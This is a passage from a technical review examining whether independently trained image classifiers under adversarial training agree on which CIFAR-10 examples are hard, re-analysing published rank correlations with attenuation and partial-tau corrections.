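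Alternatively, the labels for clean and PGD training may be swapped in the right half, which would put two PGD runs 0.0189 apart, as in the left half. Another experiment by Liu and colleagues counts against this. They trained ResNet-18 networks on clean images, tested them on corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, and compared the resulting rankings with those from clean, FGSM and PGD training. Changing an image's brightness is a fairly mild alteration, so the brightness ranking should be closest to the clean one. It was 0.1279 from the clean ranking, 0.1303 from the FGSM ranking and 0.1873 from the PGD ranking. Most of the other corruption rankings were also about equally far from the clean and FGSM rankings. This fits the right half as labelled, where FGSM is close to clean training and far from PGD, whereas swapping the labels would reverse those distances.

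The small distance between clean and FGSM training looks like an error at first, because two FGSM runs differ more from each other (0.0843) than from a clean run (0.0607). It makes sense if the FGSM rankings scatter around the clean ranking. With independent, normally distributed errors around one common ranking, the expected distance between a clean and an FGSM run is:

√( (0.0189² + 0.0843²) / 2 ) ≈ 0.061

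This is almost exactly the reported value. The same calculation for clean and PGD training gives 0.062, far below the reported 0.1713, so random variation between runs cannot explain that difference.

In the experiment with corrupted images, the distance between the clean ranking and the ranking for images with altered contrast was 0.3219. The correct baseline for unrelated rankings is 1/3, so there is hardly any agreement between the two. The baseline of 0.375 that Liu and colleagues stated would suggest more agreement.

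The contradiction is unresolved. Liu and colleagues reported the same numbers in their December 2021 preprint, three years before the journal version. Their slides for ICML 2025 repeat the definition of difficulty by average loss, but contain no comparison of architectures and no correction. Their code is public, so a direct check is possible. Training a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs took them about six hours on a machine with four GPUs, so two PGD runs of 100 epochs would take about as long. The distance between the two runs would show whether 0.0189 or 0.0857 is the right value for PGD. Repeating the comparison between architectures would take longer, since each WRN-34-10 took a day to train.

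If the left half does come from clean training, its estimates of about 0.90 and 0.92 describe how well architectures agree on which examples are hard in that setting, and the study doesn't measure their agreement under adversarial training. The main evidence left would be the 0.78 that Dong, Xu and colleagues reported for a single pair of networks, and the plots of Dong, Liu and Shang. If the left half is correctly described, different architectures agree more closely than the 0.78 suggests, at least when the score is averaged over the whole run.

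### Which values can be compared

All of these comparisons use convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. None includes a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. None uses ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and far more varied than those in CIFAR-10. The studies also share much of their training recipe, including the usual budget of 8/255, ten-step PGD with steps of 2/255, and the same momentum and weight decay (which keeps the weights small). Their agreement is therefore weak evidence about other designs, datasets or recipes.

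Values in the table below are directly comparable only when they share both a source and a score. For the two values from Dong, Xu and colleagues, the checkpoints must also match. The results of Liu and colleagues appear as two sets because they contradict each other. For these results, the last column gives the bounds on tau, followed by the estimate from the normal model.

| Source and score | Rankings compared | Reported value | Kendall's tau |
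|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Xu and colleagues, loss of trained networks | One architecture, two seeds | τ = 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues, loss of trained networks | WRN-28-10 and ResNet-18 | τ = 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Dong, Liu and Shang, learning stability | Seeds, run lengths, methods and architectures | Spearman's rho on plots, described as consistent | No direct conversion |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, left half | ResNet-18, 100 epochs, separate runs | D = 0.0189 | 0.92–0.96 (0.95) |
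| Liu and colleagues, average loss, left half | ResNet-18, 200 epochs, separate runs | D = 0.0159 | 0.94–0.97 (0.96) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, left half | WRN-34-10, 200 epochs, separate runs | D = 0.0178 | 0.93–0.96 (0.95) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, left half | ResNet-18, 100 and 200 epochs | D = 0.0232 | 0.91–0.95 (0.93) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, left half | ResNet-18 (200 epochs) and WRN-34-10 | D = 0.0299 | 0.88–0.94 (0.92) |
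| Liu and colleagues, average loss, left half | ResNet-18 (100 epochs) and WRN-34-10 | D = 0.0355 | 0.86–0.93 (0.90) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, right half | Clean training, separate runs | D = 0.0189 | 0.92–0.96 (0.95) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, right half | FGSM training, separate runs | D = 0.0843 | 0.66–0.83 (0.76) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, right half | PGD training, separate runs | D = 0.0857 | 0.66–0.83 (0.76) |
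| Liu and colleagues, average loss, right half | Clean and FGSM training | D = 0.0607 | 0.76–0.88 (0.83) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, right half | FGSM and PGD training | D = 0.1677 | 0.33–0.66 (0.52) |
| Liu and colleagues, average loss, right half | Clean and PGD training | D = 0.1713 | 0.31–0.66 (0.51) |

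## How much of the disagreement is due to the architecture?

Two runs of the same architecture agree with a tau of 0.85, so the tau of 0.78 between a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10 should be compared with 0.85 rather than 1. Correcting for the variation between runs raises the agreement between the two architectures to about 0.84, and the architecture then accounts for roughly half of their disagreement. But both estimates rest on two pairs of networks, and the same numbers could arise if one network had fitted more of the training set than the other.

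### Correcting for noise between runs

Suppose an image's score in one run is a stable value for that architecture plus noise that changes with the seed. The noise pulls the correlation between two architectures towards zero. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904, known as the attenuation formula:

r_corrected = r_AB / √(r_AA × r_BB)

Here r_AB is the correlation between a run of architecture A and a run of architecture B, r_AA is the correlation between two runs of A, and r_BB is the same for B. The formula uses Pearson correlations, so the tau values have to be converted first. Under the normal model, a tau of 0.78 converts to a Pearson correlation of 0.941, and a tau of 0.85 converts to 0.972. If r_AA and r_BB are both 0.972, the corrected correlation is 0.941/0.972, or 0.968, which converts back to a tau of 0.84.

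If each ranking were an average over a very large number of runs, the architectures would put an estimated 92% of image pairs in the same order, compared with 89% for single runs.

The same correlations also show how much of the variance in the scores comes from the architecture and how much from the seed. Runs of different architectures share 94.1% of the variance, and runs of the same architecture share 97.2%. The difference of 3.1 percentage points is due to the architecture, and the remaining 2.8% is seed noise. The architecture therefore accounts for 53% of the variance that runs of different architectures do not share.

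The two architectures put 11% of image pairs in opposite orders, and two seeds put 7.5% in opposite orders. The 3.5-point difference, about a third of the total, understates the architecture's effect because a new seed and a new architecture often reverse the same close pairs. The two percentages correspond to tau falling short of 1 by 0.22 and 0.15. In the normal model, these shortfalls combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, and 0.15² + 0.16² is about 0.22². Without any seed noise, the architecture would therefore lower tau by about 0.16, slightly more than the seeds do.

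The same calculation works on the D-distances of Liu and colleagues, since the squared distance is roughly proportional to the variance. Among their 200-epoch runs, the distance between two ResNet-18 runs was 0.0159, and between two WRN-34-10 runs it was 0.0178. If the architecture had no effect, the distance between a ResNet-18 run and a WRN-34-10 run would be about 0.0169, but it was 0.0299. The architecture therefore accounts for 68% of that squared distance. Removing the part due to random differences between runs leaves a distance of 0.0247, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.93.

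By this estimate, the architectures agree more closely than in the study by Dong, Xu and colleagues, but a larger share of the disagreement is due to architecture. Averaging the loss over all epochs should have this effect, because it reduces seed noise but keeps any lasting difference between architectures. The corrected tau is therefore more informative than the architecture's share, which can rise just because the score is less noisy. The contradiction in Liu and colleagues' distances also affects this estimate, which may describe clean training rather than adversarial training.

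### When the correction could be wrong

The 0.84 assumes that both architectures have a seed agreement of 0.85, although Dong, Xu and colleagues measured it for only one. It also treats two single measurements as exact. Small changes to these inputs move the answer noticeably:

| Seed agreement, ResNet-18 | Seed agreement, WRN-28-10 | Tau between architectures | Corrected tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
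| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The last two rows change each measured tau by only 0.02. New seeds could plausibly shift them that much, so the range 0.80 to 0.89 is a better summary than 0.84.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) shows that the formula can fail badly. Li and Ni trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and corrected the correlation between two difficulty scores within each class of about 500 images. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, which is impossible. This happens when the estimated agreement between seeds is close to zero, because the formula then divides by a tiny number. That isn't a concern here, because the formula divides by 0.972, which changes the correlation by only 3%.

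The noise in the two runs must also be independent. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of two scores taken from the same run, which would make the scores seem to agree more than they do. Separate runs avoid most of this problem. But if both architectures use the same seed, they may be trained on the images in the same order, and their errors could still be related. Dong, Xu and colleagues do not report which seeds they used for the two architectures.

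The normal model also assumes that noise is equally large for easy and hard images. But in Li and Ni's CIFAR-10 runs, one score varied much more between seeds for harder images. The rank correlation between an image's average score and the variance of that score across seeds was 0.74.

### The checkpoint

The order of closely fitted images is mostly noise, so tau also depends on how much of the training set each network has fitted. Dong, Xu and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and no safeguards against overfitting. By the end of training, it classified 99.65% of attacked training images correctly, leaving only about 175 of the 50,000 wrong. Adding data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the images, lowered the figure to 97.03% and left about 1,500 wrong. Two studies that compared final checkpoints could therefore get different values of tau because only one used augmentation.

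To see how large this effect could be, consider an extreme case in which every run puts the harder images in the same order but the easiest images in a random order. If the randomly ordered images make up a share q of the dataset, the tau between two runs is 1 − q². Tau is then 0.85 when q is 39% and 0.78 when q is 47%.

Suppose a ResNet-18 can no longer rank the easiest 39% of images by difficulty, and a WRN-28-10, which fits the training set sooner, can no longer rank the easiest 47%. Two ResNet-18s would then agree at 0.85, and a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10 would agree at 0.78. These match the published values, even though the architectures would agree perfectly about the harder half of the dataset. Two WRN-28-10s would also agree at only 0.78, so training a pair of them would test this explanation.

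### Other sources of variation

Scores that use many epochs are usually more consistent between seeds. Li and Ni trained eight ResNet-18s on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared two scores. EL2N, the size of the prediction error at a single early epoch, had a correlation of 0.55 between seeds. The other score, which measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates over the epochs after a short warm-up, had a correlation of 0.79. On CIFAR-100 the correlations were 0.58 and 0.84. The two scores differ in more than the number of epochs they use, but the gap is large on both datasets.

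*Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) also reports that scores from a single checkpoint agreed less well with their average over five runs than scores based on the history of training did. The paper's score, DUAL, had a Spearman's rho of about 0.95 with its five-run average after only 30 epochs. This figure overstates the agreement between runs, because each run is part of the average. Even five unrelated rankings would each have a correlation of about 0.45 with their average, and 0.95 corresponds to about 0.88 between two separate runs.

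The attack's random starting point probably matters little, since Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from many different starting points. The effect is easy to measure by attacking the same checkpoint twice and comparing the two rankings. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) made the equivalent comparison for a language model solving mathematics problems. They called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts, and measured the overlap between two sets of hard problems as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.751 between separately trained models and 0.798 when they tested one model twice. Testing one model twice therefore produced about 81% as much disagreement as comparing separately trained models. The proportion should be much smaller for PGD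 losses, which vary far less than a language model's answers.

Scores can differ between networks even when the random start is fixed. Pan recorded the order in which images became vulnerable during catastrophic overfitting, using the same starting points at every checkpoint. The orders from two independently trained networks had a Spearman's rho of 0.48, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.33 under a bivariate normal model. The time at which an image becomes vulnerable is thus a much noisier measure of its difficulty than its loss in a trained network.

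Training length also contributes to the disagreement. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs of 100 and 200 epochs were 0.0232 apart, whereas seed noise alone would put them about 0.0175 apart. The difference in length accounts for about 43% of the squared distance.

### Seeds and architectures in ordinary training

The most thorough study of these questions, *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), used clean images. Kwok, Anand and colleagues trained 40 copies of ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs each. They also trained 20 copies of each of several variants, including a wider and a deeper ResNet, a narrower VGG-16 and a shallower VGG-11. They then compared difficulty scores such as average loss, average accuracy and the number of times a network went from classifying an image correctly to misclassifying it.

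Single runs were noisy, and with most scores the harder images varied more. Averaging five runs did not make the ranking stable. Between two such averages, the median image moved 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score. When Kwok and colleagues split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves between the two averages.

Liu and colleagues' smallest distances look surprisingly small next to these results. Averaging five independent runs reduces noise by a factor of about 2.2, so a median movement of 3% between averages implies nearly 7% between single runs. Liu and colleagues reported a mean movement of only 1.89% between two clean runs. They used a much larger network than a ResNet-20 and a different training recipe, which may explain some of the gap.

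To find the effect of architecture, Kwok and colleagues compared each image's scores across runs of one architecture with its scores across runs of another, using a t-test (a standard test for a difference between two averages). They did this for every pair of architectures, and many images had significantly different scores. Switching between ResNet and VGG had a stronger effect than making a ResNet deeper. Differences in the number of weights explained little, and some pairs of similar size still differed clearly. The WRN-28-10 and the ResNet-18 are both residual networks, so comparing either one with a VGG might well give a tau below 0.78.

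The images that were most sensitive to architecture looked harder than those with stable scores. For most scores, the eight most sensitive images were enough to tell a VGG-16 from a ResNet-20 without error in Kwok and colleagues' held-out test runs. Using the eight least sensitive images was no better than guessing.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. With 20 runs of each architecture and a correction for testing 50,000 images, an image would count as significant if its average score differed between architectures by about two standard deviations of the seed noise. Such a shift might move an image only a short way up or down the ranking. The study therefore shows that architecture consistently affects particular images, but not how much of the disagreement it causes. Kwok and colleagues left out scores based on adversarial attacks, so different images could be sensitive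 to architecture under PGD-AT.

### A design that would separate the sources

To separate these effects, an experiment needs several architectures and several seeds for each, all with the same images, attack and training recipe. After converting each run's ranks to a normal scale, one can write the score of image i in run s of architecture a as:

y(i, a, s) = u(i) + v(i, a) + w(i, a, s)

Here u is the difficulty that all the architectures share, v is the shift in the image's difficulty that recurs across runs of one architecture, and w is the noise of a single run. The average correlation between runs of different architectures estimates the share of variance due to u. The average correlation between runs of the same architecture estimates the share due to u and v together, and the remaining variance is due to w. The 94.1%, 3.1% and 2.8% above come from this calculation with only one pair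 of runs in each average.

Five runs each of ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 would give 20 pairs of networks with the same architecture and 25 with different ones. At the speeds Liu and colleagues reported, these ten runs would take about six days on their four-GPU machine. Adding a VGG and a ResNet-18 widened to the size of the WRN would help separate the effect of design from that of size. Every run should have its own seed, even across architectures, so that the noise is independent.

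Networks compared at the same epoch can disagree partly because they learn at different speeds. Comparing them when they classify the same share of attacked training images correctly removes most of that difference, and tests whether they find the same images hard at a similar stage of learning. Reporting both comparisons would show how much of the architecture's effect comes from learning speed. Attacking each checkpoint a second time, with new random starts, would separate randomness in the attack from randomness in training.

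Averaging the scores across runs before choosing a cutoff for hard examples is better than combining yes/no labels from each run. Chakma and colleagues combined labels to exclude problems that a language model seemed unable to learn. Each of five runs gave a list of 145 to 150 problems. Excluding every problem that earned no reward in at least one run left 74, while excluding only those that earned no reward in all five left 228.

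The confidence intervals should come from resampling the training runs as well as the images, because even with 50,000 images the estimate depends on which runs are used. When Li and Ni recalculated the seed correlation of EL2N on CIFAR-10 from random sets of four of their eight runs, most results fell between 0.45 and 0.60. The 25 pairs between two architectures come from only ten networks, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. If the resampling draws the same run twice, the calculation must leave out the comparison of that run with itself, which would add a false tau of 1.

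## Do networks share adversarial hardness or ordinary difficulty?

A photograph that is badly blurred or has the wrong label is hard to classify with or without an attack. So two networks may find the same attacked images hard only because those images are also hard when clean. The published figures suggest that ordinary difficulty accounts for a good part of this overlap, but they are not enough to determine how much.

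In the simplest case, ordinary difficulty fully explains which images are hard under attack. In a two-class classifier with a straight decision boundary, an attack moves every image the same distance towards the wrong side, so their ranking by difficulty stays the same. Lee and colleagues found that attacks make hard images much harder, but this does not mean that attacks make different images hard. The ranking changes only if the attack moves some images further than others relative to the boundary, which can happen in a deep network because its sensitivity varies from image to image.

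### Agreement between training methods

Pan made the most direct comparison, as a check on a new method of fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one-step attacks. It covered 500 CIFAR-10 validation images and 16 healthy models, meaning models whose robustness had not collapsed. Pan scored how each image survived AutoAttack in each model and compared the resulting orders:

| Comparison | Kendall's tau |
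|---|---|
| Pairs of healthy models, AutoAttack (mean) | 0.82 |
| Pairs of models, 20-step PGD with five restarts | 0.870 |
| PGD and AutoAttack on the same model | 0.984 |
| Clean-difficulty baseline | 0.79 |
| Strongest surviving run without the new safeguard against collapse | 0.847 |
| Variant with altered logits | 0.624 |
| Collapsed run | 0.386 |

The values for pairs of healthy models ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Because the clean baseline was nearly as high as the mean, Pan concluded that much of the agreement is generic difficulty. The value of 0.984 also makes it unlikely that the agreement is an artifact of AutoAttack.

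All 16 models appear to share one architecture. The comparison models come from *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), which compares more than twenty training methods on equal terms. On CIFAR-10, every method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with the same learning-rate schedule, random crops and flips, and label smoothing (which moves some of the target probability from the labelled class to the others). Pan's own models follow the same protocol. The 0.82 therefore measures agreement between training methods, and the shared recipe may have raised it. It doesn't measure how well a ResNet-18 would agree with a VGG.

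It is less clear what the survival score was. "Survival" suggests a yes/no score, which would make the 0.82 a tau-b. But Pan does not say how ties were handled, and the 0.984 is too high for yes/no scores. Pan's four main CIFAR-10 runs averaged 54.8% accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD and 50.5% under AutoAttack. Even if every image that survived AutoAttack also survived PGD, tau-b between the two outcomes could not exceed 0.92. For tau-b to reach 0.984, the two attacks' results could differ on only about four of the 500 images, but the accuracy gap implies about 21. Restarting PGD five times strengthens it slightly, but probably not enough to close that gap.

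A graded score, such as the loss or margin that remains after the attack, would fit better. AutoAttack could then lower every image's score a little further than PGD does, and so defeat more images, without changing their ranking. If Pan used a graded score, the 0.82 is more comparable to Dong and colleagues' 0.78 and 0.85 than it first appears, although their figures are for training images and Pan's is for images the models had not trained on.

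### Removing clean difficulty from the comparison

It is also unclear what the 0.79 measures. It could be the correlation between a ranking by clean difficulty and each model's ranking under attack, or the agreement among the models on clean images. Pan does not define the clean score or say whether it came from the robust models or from ordinarily trained ones.

Only the first reading supports Pan's conclusion about generic difficulty. Under the second, networks could agree at 0.79 on clean images and at 0.82 on attacked ones even if the two shared rankings were unrelated.

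If the first reading is right, partial tau can estimate how much agreement remains after allowing for clean difficulty. For two networks A and B and a clean-difficulty ranking C, the formula is:

τ_AB·C = (τ_AB − τ_AC × τ_BC) / √((1 − τ_AC²)(1 − τ_BC²))

With 0.82 for the agreement between the networks and 0.79 for the correlation of each with clean difficulty, this gives:

(0.82 − 0.79²) / (1 − 0.79²) = 0.196 / 0.376 ≈ 0.52

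On the second reading, τ_AC and τ_BC are unknown, so partial tau cannot be computed.

Even on the first reading, the partial tau of 0.52 is sensitive to the correlation with clean difficulty. It would be 0.59 if that correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.79, and 0.35 if it were 0.85. It should also be compared with a baseline of about 0.22 rather than zero, because two networks that share only clean difficulty would still have a partial tau of that size under the bivariate normal model. Removing clean difficulty from the Pearson correlations instead leaves 0.62, which converts to a tau of 0.43.

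Noise in the clean score raises partial tau, whereas noise in the two rankings being compared lowers it. A clean score from a single network measures ordinary difficulty imperfectly, so the formula removes too little of the effect of that difficulty. Averaging clean losses over several separately trained networks would reduce this problem. Subtracting each image's clean loss from its adversarial loss would not solve it, because an attack raises the loss more on images that are already hard.

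A correlation near 0.79 between clean and adversarial rankings is plausible. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied 32 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each test image, they measured the gap between the two largest logits without an attack, then used the FAB attack to estimate the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Kendall's tau between these two measurements was 0.68 to 0.85 in 30 of the networks, including three vision transformers. For a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT, it was 0.75.

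These margins measure how stable a network's prediction is, whether or not it is correct. An image that the network confidently misclassifies has a large margin but also a large adversarial loss. The correlation between networks could therefore be higher or lower for losses than for margins.

Pan's data on catastrophic overfitting allow a similar calculation without the ambiguity about the baseline. The agreement to be explained is a Spearman's rho of 0.48 between the orders in which images failed in two runs. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these tended to have small clean margins at the start. In absolute value, clean margin's correlation with failure order was 0.54 in one run and 0.58 in the other, and one run's margins predicted the other run's failure order with a correlation of 0.45.

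Putting these values into the partial correlation formula lowers the correlation from 0.48 to about 0.3, so clean margins explain part of the repeated order, but probably not all of it. But the margins come from a single network, and a less noisy measure of clean difficulty might explain more.

### The effect of classes

Two networks' rankings of images by difficulty may look similar partly because the same classes are hard for both. If cats are harder than cars for every network, two networks can have a high tau even if the hardest cats for one are not the hardest for the other.

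Suppose two networks both rank each of 100 cat images as harder than each of 100 car images, but order the images within each class at random. All 10,000 cat-car pairs are concordant. About half of the 9,900 within-class pairs are concordant and half are discordant, so they roughly cancel. Tau is therefore about 10,000/19,900, or 0.50, even though the rankings agree only on which class is harder.

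The effect is stronger with more classes. Only a tenth of the image pairs in CIFAR-10 come from the same class, so if its ten classes formed separate bands of difficulty in the same order for both networks, tau would be 0.90 even with a random order inside each band.

Real classes overlap, which makes the effect much weaker. Suppose instead that each network withstands attacks on 75% of cars and 25% of cats, and that their successes within each class are unrelated. Tau-b between the yes/no outcomes is then only 0.25.

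There is good evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 overlap in difficulty. In the sample pictures published by Liu and colleagues, the planes alone cover almost the full range. Classes therefore cannot form separate bands of difficulty, and differences between them are unlikely to produce most of a tau of 0.78 or 0.82, though they could still raise it noticeably.

The remedy is to compare only images of the same class. If C_k and K_k are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs within class k, which has n_k images, and there are no ties, then:

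τ_within = Σ (C_k − K_k) / Σ (n_k(n_k − 1)/2)

In the example with cats and cars, this is zero on average. Even a set of 500 images is large enough to be useful, because with 50 images in each of ten classes, the within-class tau between two unrelated rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.03.

The values of 0.78, 0.82 and 0.85 were all calculated with the classes pooled. A better test would also report the within-class tau for each, then compute partial tau within classes to remove ordinary difficulty. Liu and colleagues also accounted for class when they trained networks on easy or hard subsets. They chose the 1,000 easiest or hardest images from each class so that a hard subset would not consist mainly of cats.

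### Shared learning order in ordinary training

Two older studies show that much the same examples are hard for different networks under ordinary training, too. The first, *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019), trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and 6 of DenseNet on ImageNet. These convolutional networks have quite different designs, and AlexNet misclassified 45% of images, compared with 24% for ResNet-50.

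At each epoch, the researchers calculated the share of an architecture's networks that classified each image correctly. This share was close to 100% for some images and close to zero for others. If the networks had learned independently, it would have been close to the average accuracy for most images. As training continued, images moved from the group that nearly all the networks got wrong to the group that nearly all got right.

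Averaging an image's share over the epochs gives a score that is high for images learned early. The score is much like a clean version of learning stability averaged over many runs. The Pearson correlation of these scores was 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50s, 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. The stronger networks first learned the images that the weaker ones could learn, then learned others.

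These correlations describe averages over many networks, so comparing them with a tau from two single runs would be misleading. A fairer comparison is the Pearson correlation between ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 under PGD-AT, which is 0.968 after correction for seed noise, almost the same as the 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet. The datasets and scores differ, but networks can clearly agree this closely without any attack.

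The shared order does not depend on particular training images either. When Hacohen and colleagues split a training set into parts and trained a group of networks on each, the groups learned the same test images in nearly the same order. There was no shared order when the images had random labels, or when small networks learned to separate points from two overlapping bell curves. AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, also learned CIFAR-10 in a different order from the networks, with a correlation of 0.35 between the two orders when it used pixel values and 0.05 when it used features from a network trained on ImageNet.

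The second study links ordinary difficulty to vulnerability. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers a network needs before its answer for an image settles. At each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar internal representations and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final answer. The answer for an easy image may settle in the first few layers, while the answer for a confusing or mislabelled one may not settle until the last.

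Prediction depth was consistent between random seeds and between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but less so between VGG-16 and a network without convolutions. Across 25 copies of VGG-16 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, an image's average prediction depth had a correlation of −0.69 with its distance from the decision boundary, so images that need more layers tend to need smaller perturbations to change their predicted class. However, Baldock and colleagues used the gradient at the clean image to estimate this distance instead of running an attack, and ordinarily trained networks have little robustness to measure.

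They also separated kinds of difficulty that a single ranking combines. Some birds flying against a blue sky look like planes, and a network consistently misclassifies them. Ostriches are easy to group with other birds once the label is known, but hard to recognise without it. Other images are unclear in both respects, and the network's answer depends on the random seed. But Kwok and colleagues found that most ordinary difficulty scores correlate strongly with a single notion of difficulty, so one clean ranking may be an adequate control for most images.

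### How far attacks change the ranking

To control for clean difficulty, one can measure the clean loss either in the adversarially trained network itself or in a network trained only on clean images. The two measurements can give different results because adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

Within most of the robust networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, images' clean margins were closely linked to their vulnerability. The link was weaker in two Wide ResNets, where tau was only 0.28 and 0.43. Both were trained with methods that directly enlarge the distance between images and the decision boundary. The second still classified 63.9% of images correctly under attack, more than most of the other networks, so a robust network's clean outputs can be a poor guide to which images are vulnerable.

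Comparing clean with adversarial training gives stronger evidence that the hard examples change. Liu and colleagues found a D-distance of 0.17 between clean and PGD difficulty, or a tau of about 0.52. Their table gives inconsistent values for the distance between two PGD runs, but both lead to the same conclusion. If the tau between PGD runs is 0.76, controlling for clean difficulty lowers it only to 0.67, and a tau of 0.95 falls to 0.93. On these figures, an ordinarily trained network's losses do not account for most of the agreement between PGD runs.

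This is consistent with the 0.52 from Pan's figures if Pan took clean difficulty from the robust models. An image could become hard because adversarial training prevents the network from using a fragile feature, such as a faint texture. The image would then be hard for the robust network even without an attack, and controlling for that network's clean loss would remove a real effect of adversarial training. Reporting both controls for the same images would show how much of the shared hardness arises this way.

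Pan gives accuracies for two collapsed runs. They classified about 92.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with about 80% for the healthy runs, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. In this respect they resemble ordinarily trained networks. The collapsed run's low tau of 0.386 suggests that a network can be good at ordinary classification without sharing the healthy models' order of hard images. However, Pan does not identify which collapsed run this value describes, and the ranking may be unreliable for a network that fails on nearly every attacked image.

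*Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the training examples that contribute most to accuracy are distinct from those that contribute most to robustness. This would be surprising if an attack merely made every image harder in proportion to its ordinary difficulty, although an example's usefulness for training is not the same as its difficulty.

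Lee and colleagues trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

The hard images were almost as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but adversarial training on them produced a network that did worse under attack than random guessing, which would get 10% right.

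Most of the hardest 10,000 images must have usable labels and contain features that an ordinary network can learn from, even though adversarial training on them fails. If most were mislabelled or too blurred to recognise, a network given ordinary training on them alone could hardly have classified 77.6% of clean test images correctly. But the experiment does not prove that attacks change the images' order of difficulty, because Liu and colleagues also obtained reasonable accuracy from ordinary training on the images that were hardest without an attack.

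## Does agreement show that the difficulty lies in the data?

Agreement alone doesn't show that the difficulty lies in the data. A ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10 may find the same attacked images hard because of the images or because of other things the two networks have in common. The evidence, mostly from ordinary training, suggests that the order of difficulty depends on the combination of dataset and kind of learner. The attack also seems to make a minority of the images themselves misleading, because people misread them too.

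### The inference and its premises

Dong, Xu and colleagues concluded from their rank correlations that hard training examples are "intrinsic of a dataset". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Independently trained networks rank the training examples alike by adversarial loss.
2. Whatever independently trained networks agree on must come from the data.
3. So the hard examples are a property of the dataset.

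The correlations support the first step. Dong, Xu and colleagues do not state the second, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The networks may agree because of what they have in common, rather than because the difficulty lies in the data. The two runs of one architecture had different random seeds, and the other comparison also changed the network's depth and width. Everything else could be the same, including the use of convolution, the loss function, the perturbation budget and the attack.

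The explanation of robust overfitting can hold without the second step, because it requires only that the same images be hard in every run. But the correlations do not show why those images are hard, or that their labels are unsuitable.

### What the networks share besides the data

Networks could agree because they all use convolution. A convolutional network builds its answer from small local patterns, so an animal that people recognise by its overall outline may be hard for every such network. Random cropping could also produce agreement, because it typically shifts a CIFAR-10 image by a few pixels, and an object at the edge of the frame can lose part of its outline whichever network is training. The loss function also matters. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to images that a network gets badly wrong, and a different loss might leave different images unlearned.

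The budget can also affect some images more than others. Suppose a grey plane is 12 brightness levels darker than the sky behind it. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lighten the plane by 8 levels and darken the sky by 8, which leaves the plane lighter than the sky. A plane 60 levels darker than the sky would stay clearly visible. Any network under this attack will tend to find the faint plane hard, but an attack that rotated the image would not affect the faint plane more than the darker one.

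Some of these shared factors seem to matter little. Hacohen and colleagues varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, initialisation and activation function in ordinary training, and the networks still learned the images in a common order. The choice of attack algorithm also has a limited effect. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, measured the smallest perturbation that changed a network's answer for each image. They used the fast gradient sign method and five other attacks, including JSMA, which works very differently, by changing a few influential pixels. Within a given network, the ranking of images from the fast gradient sign method correlated with the ranking from each of the other five attacks, with a Spearman's rho of 0.82 to 0.95.

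Liu and colleagues found that switching from clean training to training under PGD, a strong attack, changed the ranking of examples by difficulty several times more than switching architecture did. They concluded that difficulty depends mainly on the data and the type of perturbation, so even in their view it depends partly on the attack.

The kind of learner also matters, at least in ordinary training. AdaBoost learned the examples in CIFAR-10 in a very different order from the networks. Its low accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Hacohen and colleagues made AdaBoost much more accurate by giving it features from a trained network, the two orders became even less alike.

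Hacohen and colleagues also removed every non-linear step from a convolutional network, so it could compute only linear functions of the pixels. On a small set of mammal pictures, it averaged 43% accuracy, compared with 56% for the full network. The full network first learned the images that the linear one could learn, then learned others. AdaBoost, built from linear classifiers, again learned the same pictures in a different order. So the common order does not seem to depend on how complicated a function the learner can represent. It may come from convolution, gradient descent, or both.

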